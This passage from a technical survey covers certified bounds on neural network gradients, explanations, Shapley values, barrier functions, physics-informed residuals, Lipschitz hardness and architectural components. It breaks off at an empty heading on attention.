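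No method can certify a top feature over the full box of the example network because the ranking changes within it. The gradient is (2.75, −0.75) in one part and (0.75, −2.75) in another. On the smaller box where x₁ ranges from −0.1 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8, RecurJac bounds ∂f/∂x₁ by [0.75, 2.75] and gives exactly −2.75 for ∂f/∂x₂. So x₁ never outranks x₂ on this box, although the two tie wherever x₁ > 0.

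A stable explanation can still be misleading. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes gradient-based explanations as heuristics and contrasts them with abduction-based ones, which identify features that imply the decision. A gradient certificate proves that the feature ranking stays the same for nearby inputs, but not that the top features are enough to determine the decision.

### Training for stable explanations

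Small changes to an input can make an explanation highlight almost any feature an attacker chooses, and changes to the weights can hide a model's bias. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) uses interval bounds to rule out such attacks. It bounds the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, and the choice of loss determines which output the explanation is about.

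Their method carries intervals forwards through the network and then backwards through the chain rule, which gives a box containing every gradient the attacker could produce. Suppose the attacker wants the explanation to resemble a target vector. Clipping each coordinate of the target to its interval gives the closest point in the box. If the mean squared error between this point and the target exceeds a chosen threshold, the attack can't succeed. If the attacker instead wants to change the explanation as much as possible, the check uses the end of each interval that is further from the original gradient.

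The weights may vary too, so the method has to multiply two uncertain matrices. If A and B are the centres of their intervals and R and S are the respective half-widths, the product differs from AB by at most |A|S + R|B| + RS in each entry. This bound is exact if one matrix is known, but it can be loose otherwise. For example, it gives [−0.5, 2] for the product of [0, 1] and [1, 2], which is really [0, 2]. However, the whole calculation takes only about as much computation as four forward passes.

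The bounds are differentiable, so Wicker and colleagues also use them in training, by adding the sum of the interval widths Uⱼ − Lⱼ to the loss. If this sum reached zero, the gradient would be constant over the region, so the penalty pushes the network towards being linear around each training input.

They tested six datasets, and only their training method gave certificates on all of them. On two financial datasets, an attack counted as successful if it brought gender into the five most important features. For handwritten digits, the 20 targets were explanations that highlight a small square near a corner of the image. For a fully connected network with two 128-neuron layers, they certified that no image in the entire input domain produces such an explanation. Test accuracy on the digits fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the perturbation size used in training. It fell by 5% on images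 of skin conditions and 3% on chest X-rays.

A network trained on the X-rays in the ordinary way also resisted the attacks well, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify it. This may be because a stronger attack would succeed, or because the interval bounds were too loose. They did not try linear relaxations, which could have certified more of the ordinary networks.

In another experiment, Wicker and colleagues tested whether stable explanations help to reveal bias. They changed training labels to favour one group, then measured the sensitive feature's share of the total gradient size. Reliance on that feature was much clearer in networks trained with the penalty. This is useful evidence for auditing, although they recommend it only as a supplement to a full fairness evaluation.

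### Shapley values need output bounds

Another popular explanation uses Shapley values, which measure how much the output changes when a feature takes its actual value instead of one from the data. This change depends on the other features, so the Shapley value averages over all subsets S of them:

φᵢ = Σ_S w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here v(S) is the expected output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest take values from the data. The weights w(S) depend only on the size of S and add up to 1.

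In the example network, take the input (0.5, 0.5) and a dataset with the single point (−0.5, −0.5). Changing x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output by 1.75 for either value of x₂, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 1.75. Likewise, the Shapley value of x₂ is −1.75. The gradient at the input is (2.75, −2.75), which differs from the Shapley values because it measures the slope at that point instead of the change over the whole step.

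The number of subsets in a Shapley value calculation doubles with each added feature. Boetius and colleagues avoid checking each subset by grouping them according to which features they must include or exclude. Bound propagation then gives lower and upper bounds on the output difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) that hold for every subset S in a group. If the group fixes s features and includes r of them, its total weight is 1/((s + 1)·C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features from s. Adding the weighted bounds over all groups bounds the Shapley value, and splitting the groups tightens the result to any chosen precision.

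These bounds certify the value of an explanation at one input, not at neighbouring inputs. Gradients need bounds only over a region of inputs. Jacobian bounds imply rough limits on Shapley values. In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ lies in [0.75, 2.75] and x₁ changes by 1, so the Shapley value of x₁ lies between 0.75 and 2.75.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

In control, a barrier function B proves that a system can stay within a set of safe states. B has to be negative at every unsafe state, and the controller must be able to stop it from falling below zero. Suppose the state x changes at the rate ẋ = F(x) + H(x)u, where u is the control input. The condition is then:

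∇B(x)·F(x) + maxᵤ ∇B(x)·H(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0,   wherever B(x) ≥ 0

The first two terms give the fastest rate at which the controller can make B rise. The third, with α > 0, lets B fall while it is well above zero. At B = 0 this term vanishes, so the controller must be able to keep B from falling further.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at an equilibrium. It is zero there, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every path. For a discrete-time system, Li and colleagues verify this by comparing V before and after one step, which requires only bounds on network outputs. In continuous time, the condition is ∇V(x)·ẋ < 0, which involves the gradient of V. In both cases V cannot decrease at the equilibrium, so no verifier can prove a strict inequality on a box that contains it. Li and colleagues therefore add a small tolerance in the discrete-time case.

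Bounding the gradient and the dynamics by separate intervals would discard the fact that both depend on the same state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, from November 2025, therefore bounds each gradient entry by linear functions of the state:

1. **Relax the slopes.** Two lines enclose each activation's derivative as a function of its pre-activation. Multiplying by the known weights gives linear bounds on the layer's Jacobian.
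2. **Multiply the layers.** Starting from the output, the method expresses neighbouring Jacobians in terms of the same pre-activations. It bounds each product with the average of two McCormick planes.
3. **Bound the dynamics.** A first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error limit replaces F and H.
4. **Combine them.** More McCormick planes bound the products of gradient and dynamics, which gives a linear lower bound on the left side of the barrier condition.

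The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher dimensions. A linear function reaches its minimum over a simplex at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the bounds neither prove nor disprove the condition, the method splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

The experiments compare it with dReal, a solver that searches for counterexamples using the exact nonlinear formulas. All six barrier functions are tanh networks, and the linear bounds certified every one completely:

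| Hidden layers | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Where both methods finished, the linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Part of this speedup may come from the GPU, which processes many regions at once. The times also vary by a factor of over 1,000 among networks of the same size (two layers of 64 neurons), so the control problem can affect the time more than network size does. The linear bounds were not compared with verifiers for ReLU barrier functions, because those verifiers cannot handle tanh.

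### Relaxing a smooth slope

The chords for ReLU networks treat an unstable slope as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with no connection to the input. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), varies smoothly with the pre-activation z, equalling 1 at z = 0 and falling towards 0 on both sides. Enclosing this curve between two lines in z keeps the slope's connection to the input, because z has linear bounds in the inputs.

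To find the lines, the method joins the curve's endpoints by a chord. It then moves a line with the same slope up and down until it just encloses the curve. Take z from 1 to 2, where the slope of tanh falls from 0.42 to 0.07:

0.704 − 0.349z ≤ 1 − tanh²(z) ≤ 0.769 − 0.349z

The lines are only 0.065 apart, whereas an interval would have a width of 0.349.

The gain disappears when z ranges from −1 to 1, because the chord is horizontal and the lines are the constants 0.42 and 1, the same as the interval bounds. Splitting the range at zero helps, because the lines for z from 0 to 1 are 1 − 0.58z and 1.09 − 0.58z, which differ by 0.09.

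For a smooth activation, the bounds on every slope tighten as the region shrinks, whereas a ReLU whose kink passes through the region has a slope anywhere from 0 to 1, however small the region is. The drawback of smooth activations is that nearly every product of a slope and a gradient must be relaxed with McCormick planes, because both factors may vary with the input.

The barrier-function paper also prints a formula for bounding tanh itself that is not always sound. If the input range contains zero, the formula uses the tangent at the lower end of the range as the linear lower bound. For z from −0.1 to 5, this tangent reaches 4.9 at z = 5, although tanh never exceeds 1. An implementation can instead use a line parallel to the chord, as the paper does for the sigmoid.

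### Why differential equations need smooth networks

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation. It takes a time and a position as inputs and returns the solution's value there. Training minimises the residual, which is what remains when the network is put into the equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual is:

r = ∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x²

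An exact solution has r = 0 everywhere. For some equations, a small residual also guarantees a small error in the solution. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give the bound for the one-dimensional Poisson equation −u″ = a on an interval of length ℓ:

largest error ≤ (ℓ²/8) · largest residual + largest boundary error

This guarantee would be meaningless for a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. For example, the equation u″ = 0 on [−1, 1] with u = 1 at both ends has the solution u = 1. The network relu(x) + relu(−x) has the correct boundary values, and its residual is zero everywhere except at the kink at x = 0, where all the curvature lies and the residual is undefined. If we ignored the kink, the bound would give an error of zero, even though the network returns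 0 instead of 1 at x = 0.

With a smooth activation σ, we can apply the chain rule twice. If a neuron has pre-activation z and output h = σ(z), then:

```
∂h/∂x    =  σ′(z) · ∂z/∂x
∂²h/∂x²  =  σ″(z) · (∂z/∂x)²  +  σ′(z) · ∂²z/∂x²
```

Both terms in the second line are zero for ReLU away from the kinks, but they can be nonzero for tanh, where a verifier needs relaxations of both σ′ and σ″.

Barrier functions involve only first derivatives, so they do not need to be smooth so that higher derivatives exist. However, their standard definition requires a continuous gradient, and tanh consistently gave the largest safe sets in the barrier-function experiments.

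### Certifying residuals with partial-CROWN

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) introduces partial-CROWN (∂-CROWN), which bounds the residual over the whole domain. To bound the derivatives, it inserts CROWN's linear bounds on the pre-activations at each layer instead of substituting all the way back through the network. This can give looser bounds on each box, but the computation grows linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. It then uses McCormick planes to bound products such as u · ∂u/∂x.

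One pass over the whole domain is too loose to be useful, so the method repeatedly splits the box whose certified bounds are furthest from the sampled extremes. The table gives the largest squared residual found at a million random points and the certified upper bound after two million splits, computed on a laptop:

| Equation | Hidden layers | Largest sampled | Certified bound | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
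| Burgers | 8 of 20 neurons | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 of 100 | 0.00077 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 of 40 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 of 40 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last two bounds are within about 1% of the largest sampled value, so they are nearly exact. The first two are six to seven times the sampled value, and the true maximum may lie anywhere between the sampled value and the bound. Sampling can greatly underestimate the maximum. For the diffusion–sorption network, the largest squared residual among 10,000 sampled points was 0.0011, almost 20,000 times too low.

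Eiras and colleagues compared three kinds of bounds on Burgers' equation, with the same splitting procedure and 10,000 seconds for each:

| Method | Splits | Bound on the squared residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| Full backward substitution (auto_LiRPA) | 19,000 | 178 |
| Partial-CROWN | 130,000 | 13 |

Interval bounds are fast to compute but too loose, while full substitution is too slow to allow many splits. Partial-CROWN does best, but its bound after 10,000 seconds is more than 100 times the bound it reached after three days.

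Certificates for the initial and boundary conditions are much faster to compute, because they involve fewer dimensions and mostly lower-order derivatives. Each took between 0.2 seconds and 40 minutes.

A residual certificate does not automatically limit the error in the solution. Eiras and colleagues found that the residual and solution errors were correlated for Burgers' equation at different stages of training, but they give no formal guarantee. Hsiang and colleagues give one for equations with a suitable stability estimate, like the Poisson bound above. They apply it to neural operators, which map a whole input function, such as the forces acting on a system, to the whole solution. Their method bounds derivatives up to the fourth order, and the input function is fixed, so intervals are enough.

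### Certified norms

The largest residual can come from a tiny part of the domain. The Allen–Cahn network has a certified squared residual of 10.84, but its mean solution error is 0.0079. Numerical analysts often instead use norms that integrate over the domain, such as Lebesgue norms, which measure the size of a function, and Sobolev norms, which also include its derivatives.

*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on both kinds of norm. Its method, AdaQuad, divides the domain into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound the function, its Jacobian or its Hessian on each box. It multiplies the resulting bounds by the volume of each box and adds them up to bound the integral. It then refines the boxes that contribute most to the gap between the lower and upper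 bounds.

The derivative part of a first-order Sobolev norm comes from integrating (∂f/∂x₁)² + (∂f/∂x₂)² over the full box. For the example network, the gradients and areas of its pieces give an integral of exactly 35.5. Without splitting, the linear relaxation bounds the absolute value of each derivative between 0.25 and 3.25, which shows only that the integral lies between 0.5 and 84.5.

Refinement works better for this integral than for the Lipschitz constant. Near the line x₁ = x₂ < 0, smaller boxes never tighten the Lipschitz bound. The bounds on the boxes along that line stay equally loose for the integral, but each halving of the box width halves the total area of these boxes, so their contribution to the gap tends to zero.

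Second-order Sobolev norms require smooth networks, because they are not finite for a ReLU network with a kink. Gründler and colleagues prove that the gap between AdaQuad's lower and upper bounds shrinks geometrically as AdaQuad refines the boxes. Their experiments cover one and two input dimensions and include the residual of a physics-informed network.

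## Computational limits

The experiments on certified norms use at most two input dimensions, but an image classifier has hundreds or thousands. At that size, an exact Lipschitz constant may be infeasible to compute with any algorithm, relaxations lose accuracy, and each bounding pass takes more time and memory.

### A gradient that counts edges

The Max-Cut problem asks how to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. A network with one hidden layer can encode the problem, with one input and one hidden neuron for each vertex:

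```
zᵢ  =  sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ) over the neighbours j of vertex i
f   =  sum of relu(zᵢ) over all vertices i
```

The neurons that are on form one group, and those that are off form the other. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the number of neighbours of i in the other group, with a minus sign if neuron i is off. The 1-norm of the gradient adds the absolute values of these derivatives, so it counts every edge between the groups twice. The largest 1-norm over all slopes is therefore twice the maximum cut. For example, a triangle with one neuron on has two edges between the groups, and its gradient (2, −1, −1) has a 1-norm of 4.

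All the relevant slopes occur at actual inputs. For a connected graph, the pre-activations can take any values that sum to zero, so every division of the neurons into nonempty active and inactive groups occurs at some input. Because the network has no biases, scaling that input towards the origin doesn't change the activation pattern. Computing the exact ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore NP-hard even on a tiny box around the origin.

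In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) bound the same 1-norm for networks with one hidden layer. They describe the problem as "similar to" Max-Cut, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite them for the claim that the two problems are equivalent. Since Max-Cut has a good semidefinite approximation, they use a semidefinite program of the same type. The program depends only on the network's weights, so one solution gives a bound for every input.

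The sign rule still bounds individual Jacobian entries exactly over free slopes when there is one hidden layer, but finding the exact bound for even one entry is hard with two. Suppose a single input feeds n neurons with weight 1, the weights from the graph above connect these to n more neurons, and the output sums the results. If the slopes vary freely, the largest derivative is the maximum cut. But with zero biases, the weights cancel and f is 0 everywhere. Optimising exactly over free slopes can therefore be much harder than the original problem and still give a poor bound.

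### What the hardness theorems rule out

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the constant exactly for every network, but it doesn't rule out one that approximates it closely.

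Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of every single-output ReLU network within a factor of order N^(1−c), for any c > 0. Here N is the size of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the numbers of inputs and neurons. The worst-case error factor of any polynomial-time algorithm must therefore grow almost as fast as N.

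The proof uses the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them, which is among the hardest problems to approximate. The theorem allows networks outside general position. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the result as NP-hardness for networks with two hidden layers.

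The same paper points out that, by an earlier result of Froese and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant of such networks is NP-hard to approximate within any factor. For a network g with one hidden layer and g(0) = 0, it is NP-hard to decide whether g is positive anywhere. If g is never positive, relu(g(x)) is always 0 and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm that is correct within any factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would also decide whether g is positive anywhere.

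Restricting the number of inputs only partly reduces the difficulty. *Parameterized Hardness* proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d, for every ℓp norm. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can run in time ρ(d) · N^o(d) for any function ρ, so the exponent of N must grow in proportion to d.

Listing all the affine pieces already takes time of roughly this form. A layer of 1,000 neurons divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 500,501 pieces, which a computer can check one by one. With ten inputs, the maximum exceeds 10²³. Exact answers are therefore realistic for a small controller with two or three inputs, but the theorem rules out a method whose running time has an exponent that stays fixed as inputs are added.

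### What remains possible for trained networks

These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size, and their proofs choose the weights to encode a graph. They therefore don't establish how hard the problem is for a trained network. The number of unstable neurons can matter more than the total number of neurons. If only ten neurons are unstable over a region, their slopes have at most 1,024 on/off combinations, even in a network with a million neurons.

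No theorem here guarantees that training produces easy networks. Virmaux and Scaman computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of computer vision networks such as AlexNet and found extremely large values. One of their methods, SeqLip, sometimes reduced the simpler bound by a factor of 8, although Shi and colleagues caution that its results are not guaranteed bounds. Virmaux and Scaman left open whether the large values were close to the true constants.

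### Impossible patterns

Polynomial-time methods avoid the hard problem by computing looser bounds. The bounds are loose partly because these methods let each unknown ReLU slope vary independently, which allows activation patterns that no input can produce.

The identity function can be written as relu(x) − relu(−x), which has derivative s + t, where s and t are the slopes of the two ReLUs. For x ≠ 0, exactly one neuron is on, so the derivative is 1. On any box with zero in its interior, letting s and t vary independently over [0, 1] gives the range [0, 2] for the derivative.

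Stacking k copies of this function still gives the identity, but if each ReLU's slope can vary freely between 0 and 1, the derivative can take any value from 0 to 2ᵏ. For seven copies, the upper bound is 128, which equals the product of the layers' norms. Even perfect optimisation over the slopes would give 128. Splitting neurons into on and off cases without checking which inputs satisfy each case does not lower the bound either, because the case with every neuron on still gives 128.

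Relaxing each product of a slope and a gradient separately adds more error. For one of Shi and colleagues' synthetic networks, which has four layers, the exact Lipschitz constant is 12.32 and the linear relaxation gives a bound of 13.24. Splitting, which replaces the chords with fixed slopes, lowers the bound to 12.36. This removes 0.88 of the 0.92 excess, so nearly all the error on this network came from the relaxed products.

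### Relaxing one neuron at a time

The smallest convex set that contains an unstable ReLU's graph is the triangle between the chord, the line 0 and the line z. With fixed pre-activation bounds, no convex relaxation that treats neurons separately can therefore bound a network's outputs more tightly than the linear program that uses the whole triangle. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

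The same reasoning applies to the products in the gradient graph. When the slope d is free and the sign of g is unknown, the trapezoid between the two chords is the smallest convex set containing every possible pair (g, d·g), so the chords already reach the barrier. Each product has only one upper and one lower line, so backward substitution also solves the resulting linear program exactly.

Bounding Jacobians involves a further difficulty that bounding outputs does not. For relu(x) − relu(−x) on [−1, 1], the triangle relaxations give the exact output range, [−1, 1], but the derivative bound is still [0, 2]. At x = 0, each neuron considered alone may have slope 1, so any method that describes the neurons separately must allow both slopes to be 1, even if it links each neuron's slope to that neuron's pre-activation.

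LipLP, the linear program derived from LipMIP, can overestimate the largest derivative even when the neurons' kinks are at different points. In relu(x) − relu(−x − 0.1), the two neurons are never on at the same time, and the largest derivative is 1. Over [−1, 1], however, LipLP's inequalities allow a derivative of 1.91. A verifier that splits this interval finely enough to separate the two kinks computes the exact value.

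Relaxations that link several neurons can give tighter output bounds than earlier relaxations, as *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports. Its method also gave meaningful guarantees on three networks that were not trained for it. But a semidefinite program represents the product of every pair of variables, so 1,000 variables require about 500,000 distinct products.

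### Depth

Shi and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer on 16-dimensional synthetic data. The table gives upper bounds on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant around one data point, with running times in brackets. An asterisk marks the bound LipMIP had reached when it timed out.

| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 29.25 (0 s) | 36.99 (0 s) | 180.87 (0 s) |
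| LipMIP | 15.42 (7 s) | 12.32 (382 s) | 18,938* (1,000 s) |
| LipSDP | 25.88 (10 s) | 24.57 (29 s) | 49.00 (1,827 s) |
| LipBaB | 15.42 (6 s) | 13.74 (60 s) | 963.83 (61 s) |
| RecurJac | 15.45 (17 s) | 13.95 (24 s) | 195.16 (42 s) |
| Linear relaxation | 16.00 (2 s) | 13.24 (9 s) | 35.64 (22 s) |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 15.42 (5 s) | 12.36 (16 s) | 30.32 (60 s) |

With two layers, all the local methods give bounds within 4% of the exact value. With eight layers, RecurJac's bound is 5.5 times that of the linear relaxation and even exceeds the product of the layer norms, which ignores the input region.

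The linear relaxation also loses accuracy with depth. Its bound is 7% too high with four layers and at least 18% too high with eight, because splitting proves that the eight-layer constant is at most 30.32. LipMIP did not find the exact value for eight layers, so the excess could be much larger.

Two losses compound here, because looser pre-activation bounds in later layers leave more neurons unstable, and more products then need chords.

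### Size of the region

Enlarging the region has a similar effect, because more neurons may cross their kinks. For a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues varied the radius of the box around the data point:

| Method | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |
| LipMIP | 15.49 | 15.71 | 102.64* | 244.47* |
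| LipSDP | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| LipBaB | 15.49 | 17.13 | 30.59 | 56.03 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Linear relaxation | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |

LipMIP's running time rises steeply with the radius, even when the network's size stays the same. At a radius of 0.01, LipMIP takes only 8 seconds, and every local method gives the exact value. At 0.05 it takes 404 seconds, and at 0.1 it does not finish within 1,000 seconds.

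At 0.2, the bounds computed for the whole input space are tighter than most of the local ones. The linear relaxation gives 40.34, while the product of the layer norms gives 33.02. At least 7.32 of the linear relaxation's bound must come from the relaxations, because no choice of slopes between 0 and 1, even one from an impossible activation pattern, can push the Jacobian's norm above the product of the layer norms. All the values in a column are valid upper bounds, so a user can compute several and keep the smallest, which here is LipSDP's 27.27.

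A local bound can stay below the product of the norms even as the region grows. On the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, RecurJac's bound levelled off orders of magnitude below that product.

### Counting passes and memory

For a network with m layers of n neurons, CROWN's pre-activation bounds take about m²n³ multiplications. The gradient graph adds one partial Jacobian entry per neuron for each of the network's K outputs. The chords for each output depend on that output's limits, so each output needs its own bounds, which adds about K·m²n³ multiplications. Certifying a single margin (K = 1) takes roughly twice as much computation as bounding the neurons alone, and certifying a full Jacobian for ten classes takes about eleven times as much. Doubling the depth multiplies the total by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

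The chords for the norm need bounds on every entry of the final Jacobian, which adds another Kd entries for a network with K classes and d inputs. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 3,072 inputs, this is about 31,000 entries. For TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and 12,288 inputs, it is about 2.5 million.

A bound-propagation program can run out of memory before it runs out of time. The second convolutional layer of Shi and colleagues' CIFAR networks has only 9,216 weights, but as a full matrix it has 25,088 rows and 28,800 columns. That is about 720 million entries, or 2.9 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. RecurJac's original program needs such matrices and could not handle these networks.

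Parallel hardware speeds up splitting but does not change how the number of cases grows. Li and colleagues write that alpha,beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subdomains at once on a GPU. Thirty thousand cases correspond to splitting about 15 neurons in every combination, or cutting a box with six inputs into five or six slices along each input. Branch and bound can split further when it discards many cases early.

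### When a large bound is still useful

For larger convolutional networks, Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over 100 test images and did not use splitting. The times are for the linear relaxation on one GPU.

| Method | CIFAR, 4 layers | CIFAR, 6 layers | TinyImageNet, 4 layers | TinyImageNet, 6 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 1,707,253 | 365,293,440 | 1,512,185 | 87,148,664 |
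| RecurJac's relaxation | 79,275 | 12,502,332 | 24,032 | 714,189 |
| Linear relaxation | 18,638 | 1,049,448 | 4,557 | 25,096 |
| Time | 11 s | 30 s | 95 s | 137 s |

The linear relaxation improves on the product of the norms by a factor of 92 to about 3,500, but a certificate's usefulness depends on the absolute size of the bound. Suppose the pixels range from 0 to 1 in 255 steps and the correct class leads by a margin of 10. A Lipschitz constant L then guarantees a radius of 10/(2L), so the certificate covers a one-step change in every pixel only if L is at most 1,275.

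The linear bound of 688 for the small fully connected MNIST network meets this requirement. The bounds for the four-layer and six-layer CIFAR networks are about 15 and 820 times too high, respectively. For both, the guaranteed radius is smaller than the smallest possible change to a stored image, so the certificate covers only the original image.

These values also cannot be used to rank networks by sensitivity. The linear bound is 56 times higher for the six-layer CIFAR network than for the four-layer one, but the true Lipschitz constants may differ far less. Shi and colleagues report no sampled gradients to compare the bounds with, so the question Virmaux and Scaman raised about AlexNet remains open for these networks.

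Other certificates may still be possible when the norm bound is large. For example, monotonicity in one feature requires only that a single Jacobian entry keep its sign, while the norm adds up thousands of entries. If the application involves one output and a few features, bounding those entries directly avoids the looseness in the bounds on all the others.

Shi and colleagues say that their method is hard to scale to deeper networks such as ResNet, with tens of convolutional layers, on full-size ImageNet photographs.

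## Architectural limits

The certificates so far mostly concern networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs. Some other components add no error to the bounds, but attention and layer normalisation introduce new kinds of products into the gradient graph.

### Linear components

Convolution and average pooling are linear, so backward substitution through them is exact. The same holds for batch normalisation after training, because it then multiplies each channel by γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds a constant, neither of which depends on the input. Here γ is a learned scale, σ² is the variance recorded during training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

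Batch normalisation can still make the Jacobian itself large. If a channel's recorded standard deviation is 0.01, the layer multiplies that channel's slopes by about 100γ. A tighter relaxation cannot remove this increase because it is part of the true Jacobian.

Interval methods lose cancellations between consecutive linear layers, so a program that uses them should first merge such layers into a single matrix.

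### Max-pooling

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a small window. For two values, a ReLU can compute it:

max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b)

Max pooling can be written with ReLUs because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Comparing the k values of a window in pairs takes k − 1 ReLUs and adds ⌈log₂ k⌉ layers, so a 2 × 2 window adds three ReLUs and two layers, and a 3 × 3 window adds eight ReLUs and four layers. Each new ReLU is stable if one of the two values it compares is always larger. A verifier should bound the difference a − b directly, because the separate ranges of a and b may overlap even when a always exceeds b by 1.

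The rewriting also preserves the dependence between the maximum's slopes with respect to its two inputs, which sum to 1. For example, max(2x, 3x − 1) for x between 0 and 2 has slope 2 when x < 1 and slope 3 when x > 1. It is rewritten as 3x − 1 + relu(1 − x), whose slope is 3 − d, where d in [0, 1] is the slope of the relu, so the bounds are exactly [2, 3]. A method that treated the two slopes as independent unknowns d and e in [0, 1] would compute 2d + 3e and get [0, 5].

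ReLU and max pooling can be applied in either order with the same result, because relu(max(a, b)) = max(relu(a), relu(b)). Pooling first leaves one ReLU per window instead of one per value, so fewer neurons can be unstable. ExLipBaB avoids the rewriting by working with the affine pieces of the maximum.

### Residual connections

A residual block adds its input to its output, so it computes h + B relu(Ah + b). Its Jacobian is:

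I + B D A

If all the neuron slopes in a residual block are zero, the block's Jacobian is the identity matrix, whereas an ordinary layer's would be zero. This matters for certifying the sign of a derivative. Bound propagation can't certify a nonzero derivative for a plain ReLU network if every neuron in one layer is unstable, but a skip connection provides a path around that layer.

With a single feature, a residual block's slope is 1 plus a sum of weight products, each multiplied by an unknown ReLU slope. Let P be the sum of the positive products and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. If all the neurons are unstable, the block's slope lies in [1 − N, 1 + P], so it is positive whenever N < 1. For 20 such blocks in a row with N = P = 0.1, the total slope lies between about 0.12 and 6.7. With N = P = 0.5, it lies between about one millionth and 3,300, so the sign is still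 certain but the bound on the size is nearly useless. With many features, the cross terms between them also add up, and the bounds may no longer determine the sign.

Li and colleagues give a small example of this structure, a controlled system whose next state is x + 0.1·NN(x) for some network NN. The next state increases with x as long as the slope of NN stays above −10, which is much easier to certify than a positive slope.

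In a residual block, the gradient graph uses the same partial Jacobian on the skip path and the branch, so the method must add the two contributions before bounding them. Suppose the gradient g at the block's output lies in [−1, 1] and the branch multiplies its input by −0.5. The gradient at the block's input is g − 0.5g = 0.5g, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Bounding the two paths separately gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times too wide, and ten such blocks would make the range 59,049 times too wide. Linear bound propagation adds the coefficients and gets the exact range. RecurJac would lose the cancellation even if we rewrote the skip path as a row of always-on neurons, because it uses intervals wherever the sign of g is unknown.

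The original ResNet, a widely used image classifier, applies a ReLU after each addition. If that ReLU is unstable, its slope may be zero, and the skip path no longer guarantees anything. Residual connections also do not stop errors inside the branches from accumulating, so the difficulty with deep ResNets that Shi and colleagues reported in 2022 remains.

### Leaky ReLU

A leaky ReLU with slope α on the negative side narrows the range of an unstable slope from [0, 1] to [α, 1]. We can write such a slope as α + (1 − α)d, with d in [0, 1]. Its product with a gradient g is then αg + (1 − α)dg. Only the second term needs chords, so for the same limits on g, the gap between them is 1 − α times the gap for a standard ReLU.

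In the example network, replacing every ReLU with a leaky one of slope 0.3 has a larger effect, because the limits on g tighten as well:

| Activation | True range of ∂f/∂x₁ | Linear relaxation | Excess at each end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | [0.75, 2.75] | [0.25, 3.25] | 0.5 |
| Leaky ReLU, α = 0.3 | [1.35, 2.75] | [1.105, 2.995] | 0.245 |

Leaky ReLUs with the common slope of α = 0.01 for negative inputs would change almost nothing. They also have a drawback, because a leaky ReLU whose input is always negative still passes a fraction α of the gradient, whereas an ordinary ReLU would remove every path through it.

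### Attention

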